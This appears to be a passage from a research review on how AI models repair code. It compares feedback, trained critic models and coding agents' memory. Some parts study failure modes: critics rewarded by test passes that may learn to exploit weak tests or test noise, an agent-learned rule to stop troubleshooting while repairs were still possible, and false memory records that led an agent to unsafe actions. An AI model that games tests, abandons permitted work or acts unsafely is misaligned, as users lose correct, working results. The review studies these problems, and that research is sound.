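Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from which tests the model could see. Olausson and colleagues and Arimbur gave the repairer failures from the same tests that graded its programs, and repair often beat fresh sampling. Zheng and colleagues and Gu and colleagues kept most tests hidden. Simple repair had mixed results in the Zheng study and beat fresh sampling for all three models in the table only with reasoning prompts. In the Gu study, it consistently lost to fresh sampling. A repair loop with few visible tests gets less information from each failure and may stop on a program that is still wrong. The hidden-test studies also used hard contest problems, so the effects of hidden tests and problem difficulty can't be separated using the available results.

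The error message matters for a similar reason. When it identifies the fault, as a name error does, a repair needs little diagnosis, and a fresh sample would discard a nearly correct program. A wrong output on a difficult problem may mean the whole approach is wrong, in which case the old program hinders the next attempt more than it helps.

Stronger models get more from a single repair. Sharony and colleagues had four models repair the same set of about 45,000 starting programs, proposing three edits for each. At least one edit worked for 27% of the programs with the weakest repairer, and for 54% and 58% with the best two. But stronger models also write better fresh samples, so using a stronger model favours repair only if the repair rate rises faster than the success rate of fresh samples.

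Repair often doesn't beat fresh attempts for small models. In the placebo study, repair with very small models only tied with fresh sampling, and *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that fresh samples beat self-repair for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better with independent attempts, even though it is strong at programming. Skill at revising is partly separate from skill at programming, which is why the training in *RLEF* could turn a near tie into a clear lead for repair.

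A failed fresh sample suggests that the task is hard. A failed repair suggests this too, but also that the program being repaired is a bad starting point, which a fresh attempt avoids. This would explain why restarts helped the weaker models in the decay study and why Zheng and colleagues found that loops of three programs were long enough. It also fits FeedbackEval, where results levelled off after two or three rounds.

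Together, these results favour writing several first programs and giving each one or two repairs, or more when the message identifies the fault. Arimbur similarly suggests that weaker models repair errors that the message explains and draw fresh samples after wrong outputs, but did not test this approach.

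## Can models learn to give better feedback?

In the 2023 critic-swap experiment, repair improved when a stronger model explained the fault. This isn't possible when the repairer is already the strongest model available. If feedback is what limits repair, training a better critic should also raise the repair success rate without changing the repairer.

Deciding which critiques to reward is difficult. People can rate them, but that is slow, and a critique that reads well may not lead to a correct program. Most recent methods therefore give each critique to the repairer and base the critic's reward on the revised answer.

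### An early version without code

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a critic this way for three tasks: planning everyday activities, summarising passages and sorting words alphabetically. The critic had 770 million parameters. The repairer, GPT-3, was more than 200 times larger and remained unchanged.

The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to how closely GPT-3's revised answer matched a correct one. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the word lists correctly without critiques, 38.9% with critiques from the imitation stage, and 66.1% with critiques from after reinforcement learning. The imitation stage may have lowered accuracy because the example critiques described artificial mistakes that GPT-3 did not usually make.

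But the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." gave 65.9%, a difference of about two lists in 1,000. On this task, reinforcement learning mostly stopped the critic from making results worse. Correct critiques gave 75.9%, so better feedback could still have helped. The trained critic did better on planning, where one measure of word overlap with a correct plan was 15.8 with the fixed sentence, 22.1 with the critic and 40.7 with critiques written by people.

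### How CTRL trains a critic

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to code in 2025 with a method called CTRL. The critic and the repairer both start as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic is trained. It learns from 18,820 programming problems with tests, as follows:

1. The model writes a program, and software runs the tests.
2. Software turns the result into a hint. If the program fails some tests, the hint gives a failing input with the expected and actual output. If it crashes, the hint gives the code and the error. The hint for a program that fails every test recommends a fresh start, and the hint for a correct program recommends brief praise.
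3. The model writes a critique after reading the hint, which it must not mention. Xie and colleagues discard any critique that does.
4. Fine-tuning trains the critic to write the same critiques without the hint. It now has to infer from the code what the tests had revealed.
5. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes several critiques of one program, again without test results. The repairer writes a new program from each critique. The critique earns 1 if that program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
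6. Training makes the critiques that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each change depends on the *group-relative advantage*. If critique *i* earns reward R_i, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

> A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Suppose one of four critiques leads to a passing program. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The successful critique has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

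If three of the four succeed, each success gets an advantage of only 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. Training therefore concentrates on programs whose repair depends on the critique. CTRL uses groups of eight.

The reward applies to the whole critique, so if the program passes, a false sentence gets as much reward as a true one. A wrong critique also gets full credit if the repairer ignores it and succeeds anyway. Averaging over many groups should reduce this noise but can't remove it from any single example.

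### What training changed

The table shows results on CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the repairer. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all programs. The model used test results while revising its programs only in the second and third rows.

| Feedback | Correct | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test output | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Self-critique of the test output | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
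| Self-critique without tests | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Fully trained critic | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Fully trained critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

The second and third rows suggest that having a model reason about test output works better than passing it on raw. About half of the 2.8 points gained by explaining the output came from leaving correct programs alone. A loop that stopped once the tests passed would get this benefit without a critic, reducing the explanations' lead to about 1.5 points.

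The benefit also seems to depend on the critic's ability. In a small experiment with untrained critics that saw test results, a 7-billion-parameter repairer solved a third fewer problems with help from a critic of the same size, while a 32-billion-parameter repairer solved 50% more with a critic of its own size. The reported percentages suggest that each repairer had solved only about ten problems beforehand, so these are changes of three to five problems.

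After full training, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. Fine-tuning alone did not improve the final score, because the critic broke almost as many programs as it fixed. Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points, 2.2 from breaking fewer correct programs and 1.2 from fixing more faulty ones.

The trained critic also did better than GPT-4o as a critic for the same repairer. After five rounds, 16.24% of programs were correct with the trained critic, 12.48% with GPT-4o and 9.21% with the untrained model. The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. One round with the trained critic raised the score from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+.

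### Can a weaker model guide a stronger one?

Xie and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the repairer without retraining the critic.

| Critic for GPT-4o | CodeContests, one round | CodeContests, five rounds | LiveCodeBench, one round | LiveCodeBench, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o itself | 21.0% | 20.6% | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 20.2% | 19.5% | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained | 23.0% | 25.5% | 33.4% | 34.1% |

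Before any revision, GPT-4o scored 20.6% on CodeContests, far above Qwen2.5-Coder's 7.9%. Five rounds of revision using its own critiques brought no net improvement, while five rounds with the trained critic added almost 5 points. This suggests that a model that is weaker at coding can learn to give useful feedback to a stronger one, at least on this benchmark.

On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained one did. The two models started out almost equally good there, at 32.3% and 30.5%, so this result is little evidence about whether weak models can guide strong ones. But it shows that what a critic learns with one repairer may not carry over to another. The trained critic also broke three times as many correct programs on CodeContests when the repairer was GPT-4o, with a rate of 2.55% after one round.

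### Diagnosis or dictation?

A critic that is rewarded when a program passes might learn to describe a solution instead of finding the fault, since the reward is the same either way. Xie and colleagues instructed the critic not to provide direct solutions, and the three sample critiques in their paper contain no corrected program.

Two of the samples nevertheless come close to dictating a solution. In the first, the program must decide whether numbers in a circle can match a list of which neighbours are equal. The critique correctly points out that the program mishandles the place where the circle closes. It then recommends a union-find structure, a standard way to track which items belong together, and lists the steps for using it. A repairer could follow those steps without looking at its old program.

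In the second, the task is to count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* 0s or at most *k* 1s. The faulty program counts each kind and adds the totals, so it double-counts any stretch that meets both conditions. The critique mentions the overlap, but its main advice is to abandon the method and check every stretch in turn.

Measurements of the revised code also suggest rewriting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.48 with self-critique and 0.31 with the trained critic. Xie and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as the critic's willingness to recommend major changes when a program needs them. They may be right, since a program built on the wrong idea needs replacing. An experimenter could test whether the critic is diagnosing the old program or supplying a plan for a new one by giving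 the repairer the critique without the old program. If the repairer succeeded just as often, the critic would be supplying a plan.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a possible safeguard, though for rewriting questions rather than repairing code. A judge model measures how predictable the correct answer is before and after a helper model rewords the question, and the helper loses reward if its rewording makes the answer too much easier to predict. A code critic would need a generous threshold, because an accurate diagnosis also makes the correct program easier to predict.

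Weak tests are another risk. CTRL's critic never sees the tests during reinforcement learning, so it can't easily tell the repairer to hard-code their answers. But it can learn to recommend methods that pass only because the tests are weak. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with its critiques timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals and 8.9% of those revised with GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive solutions. Advice to check every case, as in the second sample, would also cause timeouts, and training would reward it if few of the tests had large inputs.

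Better tests would give a more reliable reward. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write them and bases its reward on whether the tests accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) changes the repairer's reward instead. A revision gets no reward if it fails any test that the old program passed, including tests the model never sees.

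### Rewarding the verdict as well as the revision

A critic must also recognise when an answer needs no repair. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics on school mathematics problems and found that a reward based only on the revised answer doesn't teach this well. When they rewarded every correct final answer equally, the critics left too many errors in place. A larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one led the critics to fix more errors, but they still caused correct answers to be changed to wrong ones.

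To fix this, Xi and colleagues first reward the critic only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. In a second stage, they add a reward for the revised answer and keep the one for the verdict. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others. For mathematics, *RefCritic* (2025) also combines the two rewards.

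*ReCrit* (2026) reports a similar pattern on science questions. When training rewarded only the final answer, critiques improved accuracy by just 0.17 points, because they gained 3.89 points by correcting wrong answers but lost 3.72 by making correct answers wrong. The full method, which assigns different rewards for repairing, preserving and damaging answers, gained 8.97 points.

CTRL may have partly avoided this problem through its fine-tuning stage, where the hints indicated whether each program was correct. The model's score for telling correct programs from faulty ones rose from 61 to 69 out of 100 in that stage and stayed there after reinforcement learning.

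### Rewarding the share of better revisions

Many tasks have no tests. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) instead reward a critique by the share of the resulting revisions that a judge model prefers to the original answer. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the repairer writes five revisions from each critique. The judge compares every revision with the original twice, once in each order, so ten judgements determine each critique's reward.

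Five critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters were trained on tasks that included code. The reward came from a judge's preferences, but the revised code also did better on tests. Accuracy on MBPP after revision was 1.7 to 4.7 points higher than with the same critics before training. The best of the five, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reached 41.1%, close to the 41.6% reached with a 70-billion-parameter critic that did not have this training.

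Yu and colleagues also trained critics to write critiques that a judge preferred. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MBPP+ but slightly lowered it on MBPP. In direct comparisons, people preferred these critiques to those from the untrained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, but the resulting revisions were no better. The critiques tended to be thorough but vague about what to change. These results are a good reason to judge feedback by the repairs it produces rather than by how convincing it sounds.

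### Critiques that list what the program must do

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critique a fixed structure. The critique lists what a correct program must do, compares the draft with that list and adds boundary cases to check. The critic is a 7-billion-parameter model originally trained to write computer-checked proofs, a task that also requires breaking a goal into smaller ones. Here it doesn't write proofs about the code.

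Its reward has two parts. The first is the revised program's test score minus the draft's. All the critiques in a group concern the same draft, so subtracting the draft's score doesn't change their group-relative advantages. Because the test score gives partial credit, the critic can learn even when no revision passes every test. The second part rewards critiques for resembling those of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and for receiving a high quality rating from GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues warn that without this part, training becomes unstable and the critic may exploit noise in the test results.

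The repairer in each row below was Qwen3-Coder-30B. Reflexion's critic was a different 8-billion-parameter model, which saw test results.

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench, out of 175 | BigCodeBench Hard, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|
| None, one program | 36 | 51 |
| Reflexion | 64 | 54 |
| SCOPE, untrained critic | 64 | Not reported |
| SCOPE, fine-tuned critic | 62 | 62 |
| SCOPE, fully trained critic | 69 | 63 |

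SCOPE solved the most tasks on both benchmarks, but most of its LiveCodeBench gain came from the untrained critic, which added 28 tasks. Training added five more. On BigCodeBench, reinforcement learning gained four tasks and lost three compared with fine-tuning alone. These results are encouraging for structured critiques but only weak evidence that training improved them. SCOPE also gets extra attempts in the comparison with a single program.

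SCOPE's successful repairs on BigCodeBench changed a median of 28 lines, compared with 35 for Reflexion. Zhang and colleagues describe them as more surgical, though the median change was still 58% of the original program's length.

### Marking a line instead of explaining it

*FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) trains a much smaller model to mark the lines most likely to contain the fault, without writing a critique. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites *FLARE* as an example of making feedback more precise.

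Language models tend to be less confident where they make mistakes, and FLARE relies on this. As the model writes a program, software records the probability of each token. A name such as `max_retries` may take three tokens, so FLARE multiplies their probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the name gets 0.36. A small network then reads the whole program with these figures and scores each name, operator and keyword. A line's score is the highest score of anything on it.

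The repairer receives the task, the program, the test output and one marked line, and writes a complete new program. FLARE can also try the ten most suspicious lines separately and keep the revision that passes the largest number of visible tests. It repeats this for up to five rounds. Training the network on 10,504 faulty programs took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the repairer and measured the effects of the marked line and the test output separately. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

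| Feedback | LiveCodeBench, one revision per round | LiveCodeBench, ten per round | BigCodeBench, one per round | BigCodeBench, ten per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test output | 50.3% | 58.3% | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| Marked line | 50.9% | 55.4% | 50.4% | 58.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 69.7% |

Ten fresh samples solved 63.4% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 62.0% of the BigCodeBench tasks. Repair with only test output did worse than this on both benchmarks, even with ten revisions per round, but repair that also used the marked lines did better. Repair was therefore worth using only with the more precise feedback. On LiveCodeBench, FLARE and fresh sampling used similar numbers of tokens per task, about 28,400 and 25,500 respectively.

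Some of the gain with ten revisions may come from variety, since each prompt points to a different line. Marking lines at random would test this. But variety between prompts can't explain the gain of almost 5 points with one revision per round. FLARE with ten revisions beat ten fresh samples in nine of ten comparisons across five repairers and two benchmarks. The exception was Qwen3-8B, the smallest repairer with a published size, on LiveCodeBench.

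These results look more favourable to fault locations than the earlier ones from Jha and from Shi and colleagues. Differences in the settings may explain this. Jha's models filled a gap where the suspicious lines had been, and Shi's agents could search a project themselves. FLARE's repairers could rewrite the whole program but had no tools for investigating it. FLARE's locations were also fairly accurate. In 100 failed programs, it ranked the first faulty line at the top 67 times, while a language model asked directly found it 51 times.

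Many programs remained unrepaired even when the repairer knew which line was faulty. Yao and colleagues read 418 final programs that were still wrong and attributed 253 of the failures to the repairer's reasoning. In one task, buying *k* units of a product costs *k*² times its price, so each further unit costs more than the last. The correct solution repeatedly buys the cheapest next unit, but the model searched for a target number of units instead. In another 88 programs, the repairer misread the task. Marking the faulty line would not supply the missing idea in such cases.

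### Training the critic and the programmer together

If the repairer is also a bottleneck, one response is to train both models. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) does this with two sets of adjustments to the same base model, one for writing programs and one for criticising them. The critic predicts whether each program will pass and gives a short diagnosis. Its predictions for a group of programs influence the training of the program-writing model only to the extent that they agree with the actual test results.

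With Qwen3-8B as the base, fine-tuning the programmer gave an average score of 40.1% on six benchmarks. Adding a trained critic that only ranked its programs raised this to 42.5%. Reinforcement learning for the programmer without a critic gave 44.9%, and training the programmer and critic together gave 48.3%.

Because the programmer changes too, this doesn't test whether better feedback alone improves repair. The critic shapes the programmer's training, chooses which programs to run and writes feedback when they all fail, so the 3.4-point gain from adding it doesn't show how much its written feedback helped.

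## Does feedback quality also limit coding agents that work over many steps?

Most of the experiments so far used one short program and a fixed set of tests. A coding agent that edits a whole repository, the files that make up a software project, also decides which tests to run and when to stop. The project may have no test for the behaviour a user wants, so the agent has to write one or do without. A change that fixes one feature can break another in a different file. The agent also keeps earlier test results in its context, so it can act on a result from code it has since rewritten.

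### Finding a correct program and losing it

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured how often a loop reaches a correct program and then breaks it. They took 30 faulty HumanEval programs from FeedbackEval and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, revise each one three times, even if it was already correct. Six kinds of feedback and five repetitions made 900 runs. With up-to-date test results as feedback, the runs went like this:

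| Revision | Correct at this point | Correct at this point or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 85.3% |

In 16% of the runs, the agent wrote a correct program but did not end with one. With only a pass/fail signal, this happened in 8% of runs. A study that counted a task as solved once any version passed would miss this and report slow but steady progress.

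Forcing the model to continue makes the problem look worse than it is, since a loop with reliable tests would stop at the first correct program. But the loop needs those tests to stop at the right point. When Gao and colleagues replayed the 900 runs and let the model decide when it was finished, it almost always submitted a program, and 29.5% of those programs were wrong. Also requiring the visible tests to pass cut that to 2.4%, and the share of runs that ended with a correct submission rose from 70.3% to 77.8%.

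### Feedback about code that has changed

To test out-of-date feedback fairly, Gao and colleagues had to start from the same program for every kind of feedback. For 27 of the tasks, they saved one wrong and one correct program, then asked the model to revise each one once. The model could return the program unchanged. In the out-of-date condition, it saw the correct program with test results from the wrong one. The placebo was neutral text with the same number of characters as the test results. Each figure below is out of 135 revisions.

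| Starting program | Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | None | 97 repaired | 126 repaired |
| Wrong | Placebo | 105 repaired | 119 repaired |
| Wrong | Pass/fail signal | 105 repaired | 115 repaired |
| Wrong | Up-to-date test results | 113 repaired | 120 repaired |
| Correct | None | 0 broken | 10 broken |
| Correct | Placebo | 2 broken | 17 broken |
| Correct | Pass/fail signal | 0 broken | 4 broken |
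| Correct | Up-to-date test results | 5 broken | 4 broken |
| Correct | Out-of-date test results | 12 broken | 34 broken |

The larger model broke a quarter of the correct programs after reading out-of-date results, compared with 3% after reading current ones. The difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% interval of 9 to 37. This was the only planned comparison, for either model, that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

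Outdated test results can lead a model to undo a correct fix. In one task, the program must encrypt text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet. The program originally moved letters 12 places, and the model had already changed the 12 to a 4. The old test results listed real inputs and their correct outputs, but they also reported that the program failed. In all five repetitions, the smaller model responded by changing the 4 back to 12.

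The placebo also led the larger model to break 17 programs, so wrong information accounts for only part of the harm. The model edited already correct programs 78% of the time after reading the placebo and 47% after reading current results. Current results probably helped mainly by showing that the program needed no repair.

The feedback made little difference on the incorrect programs, and the larger model repaired most of them without it. This result provides little evidence about harder faults, because Gao and colleagues could only use tasks for which the smaller model had already produced a correct program.

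Their remedy is to attach a fingerprint to every test result, a short string computed from the program's text that changes with any edit. If a result's fingerprint doesn't match the current program, the loop runs the tests again or leaves the code alone. On the recorded revisions, this rule blocks all 46 breakages in the last row of the table, but only because it rejects exactly the feedback that defines that row.

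A better test used 540 new runs with the 7-billion-parameter model. Half had a guard that used fingerprints, accepted a revision only if the new program passed a further set of tests, and kept the last good version. The runs with the guard broke none of 135 correct programs, compared with 13 of 135 without it. But they also repaired fewer wrong programs (93 of 135, compared with 100), and slightly fewer of them ended with an accepted, correct program (211 of 270, compared with 219). All 13 breakages came from three tasks, so even the benefit could be due to chance.

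Gao and colleagues then tested four models on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, with current or out-of-date feedback and with or without the guard. Each model made 288 attempts, and none had more than 12 accepted as complete, with most attempts running out of permitted actions first. There is reasonably good evidence that out-of-date feedback does harm for short functions and small models, but this experiment couldn't show whether it matters in a repository.

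### Failure reports from a simulated user

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger agents on FeatureLoop, a benchmark they introduce in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. It has 61 tasks from 34 software projects. Each task works toward one goal in two to eight stages, and everything from earlier stages has to keep working. In a task based on the drawing program Excalidraw, the agent first adds a menu for creating connected shapes and later must make the connecting arrows follow the shapes when a user drags them.

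Twelve models released or updated between July and September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, attempted every task in three workflows:

| Workflow | What the agent receives | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All requirements at once, in one session | 40.3% |
| Staged | One set of requirements at a time, with one response to each | 51.6% |
| Staged with failure reports | The same, plus up to two failure reports per stage | 64.1% |

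One of the twelve, Hy4-Preview, also wrote the failure reports for all of them. It received the current test results and a prepared description of what a user would notice when each check failed. It chose at most two of these problems and described them in ordinary words, without test names, code or the reference solution. For example, it might write that an arrow stays in its old position after a drag. The agent gets a symptom, as it would from an error message, and has to diagnose the cause itself.

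Of 733 stages that failed after the first response and led to a report, agents got only 113 (15.4%) completely correct within two revisions. This measure is strict because every requirement so far had to pass, while each report covered at most two problems. An unrepaired fault can also count again at the next stage. But agents did little better on individual failed requirements. They repaired 91 of 455 (20%), and some other requirement remained unmet after 19 of those repairs.

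Feng and colleagues used the same kind of report throughout, so they can't say whether the reports held the agents back or the agents failed to use good reports, nor how much a better kind would have helped. The gain of 12.5 points from adding reports also includes the benefit of extra attempts, and the average run used 47% more tokens with reports. Adding a condition in which the agent learned only that something was still wrong would separate the effect of the reports' content from that of the extra attempts.

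The models gained very different amounts from the same kind of report. Grok 4.6 completed 37.7% of the tasks without reports and 63.9% with them. Hy3 improved only from 32.8% to 36.1%, although it received the most reports, about four per task. At least some of the limit therefore comes from the model making the repairs.

The agents' own checks were another weakness. Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that ended in failure with reports enabled. In 198 of them, the agent had either not tested the behaviour as a user would encounter it or had tested a substitute. For example, an internal routine for merging data could pass the agent's test while the live service continued to use the old code. This resembles the false passes models get from self-written tests, except that here the test may give a correct result for the code it runs but run the wrong code. However, the labels come from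 reading the runs, and no experiment measured how many failures would disappear if agents were forced to make the right check.

Repairs and new features also damaged earlier work. Of 642 requirements that had passed and were checked again at a later stage, 73 (11.4%) failed. Grok 4.6 recovered from failures most often but was the worst at preserving what already worked.

### When a tool refuses a call

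Agents act through tools, which are operations that software provides. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call* containing the tool's name and values for its named fields. If the call has the wrong form, the software rejects it and returns a message, which serves as feedback to the agent.

Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026), in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, studied these refusals in LibreDB Studio, a program for working with databases. They ran its agent 8,199 times, using 39 open models on a local computer and one commercial model. At the end of most tasks, the agent had to file a report citing evidence for each claim. The tool for filing this report produced 69% of the 14,008 refusals.

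For ten days the logs recorded only which fields were wrong, not what the models had written. When the researchers began saving the models' output for a sample of calls, they found correct answers in the wrong fields. One model recommended adding a database index, which speeds up searches. It put the database command in the field for the type of change, labeled its rationale "reason", and supplied one piece of evidence where the tool expected a list. The server returned an error listing three missing fields. The model sent a call with the same mistakes four times.

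Another message was misleading. The tool for presenting an answer required a field called "presentation". A model put that field in its report instead, and the server returned an instruction to remove the field. The server then failed the run because the answer had no presentation.

Bozoğlan and colleagues made five changes to the server and kept the models, prompts and tasks the same. The first four made the server more tolerant, for instance by accepting "reason" for "rationale" when the meaning was clear. The fifth mainly changed the wording of a message, which now gives the proper place for a field that belongs to another tool.

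| Model | Successful runs before | Successful runs after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Cogito 8B | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| GLM-4 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The large gains are weak evidence that better messages help, because most of the changes removed the need for a repair. The researchers also chose models with low scores, which tend to rise on a second test, and three of the earlier scores combined runs from different days and settings. They tested only one change by itself, a more tolerant way of recognising tool calls that models wrote as ordinary text, and it made no clear difference.

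Bozoğlan and colleagues conclude that lack of information can't fully explain the failures, since the refusal named the missing fields and the models still didn't correct them. That conclusion may be premature. The refusal described only a symptom, that fields were missing, when the model had supplied all three values. A message telling the model to move the command from one named field to another would have given a diagnosis, but nobody tested that message separately.

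Part of the problem may also be the failed attempt itself rather than the message that comes with it. In Gumaan's experiments on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the probability of repeating a failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the failure was in the transcript. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the repetition. İşcan's small models also did worse after being shown their own failed programs.

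### Wrong lessons that outlast the task

A wrong critique in an ordinary repair loop disappears when the task ends, but some agents save notes about what they have learned and read them before later tasks. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a wrong note therefore does more damage the longer an agent keeps it.

Agents can easily write wrong notes. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent often knows only whether a long run succeeded, so it has to guess which of many actions mattered. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) gives an example of a harmful rule that came from failed runs: stop troubleshooting after three unsuccessful explanations and pass the problem on, even when repairs are still possible.

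The notes can be wrong about the task. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old logs of GPT-3.5 using Reflexion in simulated households. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. After it failed, all 14 of its notes described a task with a tomato and a microwave, although it saw the correct task before every attempt. On one HumanEval coding problem, the agent wrote nearly the same diagnosis nine times.

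Dixit and colleagues reran 16 household tasks on which the agent's notes had been repetitive, erasing the notes before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how it had done on those with its notes. Two cases are thin evidence, and they involve retrying the same task rather than applying lessons to new ones.

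In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on coding agents. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 150 tasks and changed a single record in its memory, such as whether a project protects its main branch from being overwritten.

| Stored record | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the record reduced success almost as much as falsifying it, so most of the loss came from lacking correct information. Unlike removing the record, falsifying it also caused unsafe actions.

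Peng and colleagues also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything but the memory between tasks. When the memory held a wrong record, the agent failed every first task and 99% of the later ones. When their system checked and corrected the record during the first task, the agent completed 93% of the later tasks. The tasks were designed to require the record, so the agent also failed every task without it. The records contained facts about a project, not explanations of a failure, so the result shows how an error persists rather than how harmful a wrong diagnosis is.

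*Is this machine playing?* (2026) tested the effect of a false belief that an agent had saved in its notes. The agent was building towers and had written that it must throw the towers into place rather than place them directly. Erasing every mention of this belief significantly raised the agent's score for its tallest tower.

In more ordinary use, stored lessons help more often than they harm. Lee and colleagues tested agents on household, science, crafting, shopping and app tasks. The average score was 79.5 without memory and 87.0 with a set of short lessons. When the agent could also look up the run behind each lesson, the score rose to 90.2. The number of failures that a judge model attributed to wrong or misapplied lessons also fell, from 26 to 13. The judge also examined failures across five memory methods, on tasks the agent had always solved without memory. It traced 52% of these failures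 to a stored item the agent had followed, most often a wrong one.

Results from real repositories are more modest. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through earlier tasks from a project before attempting a new one from SWE-bench Verified. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, five memory systems raised its success rate from 35.3% to an average of 39.9%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, they caused failures in 2.5% of comparisons when the earlier tasks were relevant and 3.7% when the history included unrelated ones. The researchers read the failed runs and found 115 in which memory had visibly influenced the mistake. Agents tended to reuse an old solution without checking that it fitted the new task.

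None of these experiments compares the same wrong explanation used once and stored for later. That comparison would measure the extra harm directly.

### Which single-function findings hold for agents?

Beyond single functions, the best-supported finding is that misleading feedback can be worse than none. Wrong records led a current model to take unsafe actions, and small models were told, in a contradictory refusal, to discard part of a correct answer. The tests that agents write for themselves are also still unreliable, and in a large project an agent can test the wrong component.

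The central claim, that a better explanation would let the same repairer fix more faults, has not been tested directly at this scale. A direct test would give an agent the same failed change to a repository with explanations of differing quality, then run the project's full tests. FeedbackEval found that reference-informed critiques worked better than test results as feedback on SWE-bench Verified, but it limited each repair to one function. FeatureLoop suggests that a useful explanation would often have to cover more than one function. On the nine tasks that no model completed, 32% of the failures came mainly from parts of the program that handled the same data inconsistently. For those failures, the critic would have to explain how several components should fit together, not just point to one faulty line.

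It is also unclear when an agent should abandon a repair. None of the repository studies described here compares further repairs with fresh attempts at equal cost. Gao and colleagues varied the limit on revisions from one to eight and found no significant effect, but their agents seldom reached the limit. Restarting helped weaker models on HumanEval, where it discarded only one short function, but in a repository it could discard hours of correct work. Returning to the last version that passed its tests may be better, provided those tests cover what the user asked for.
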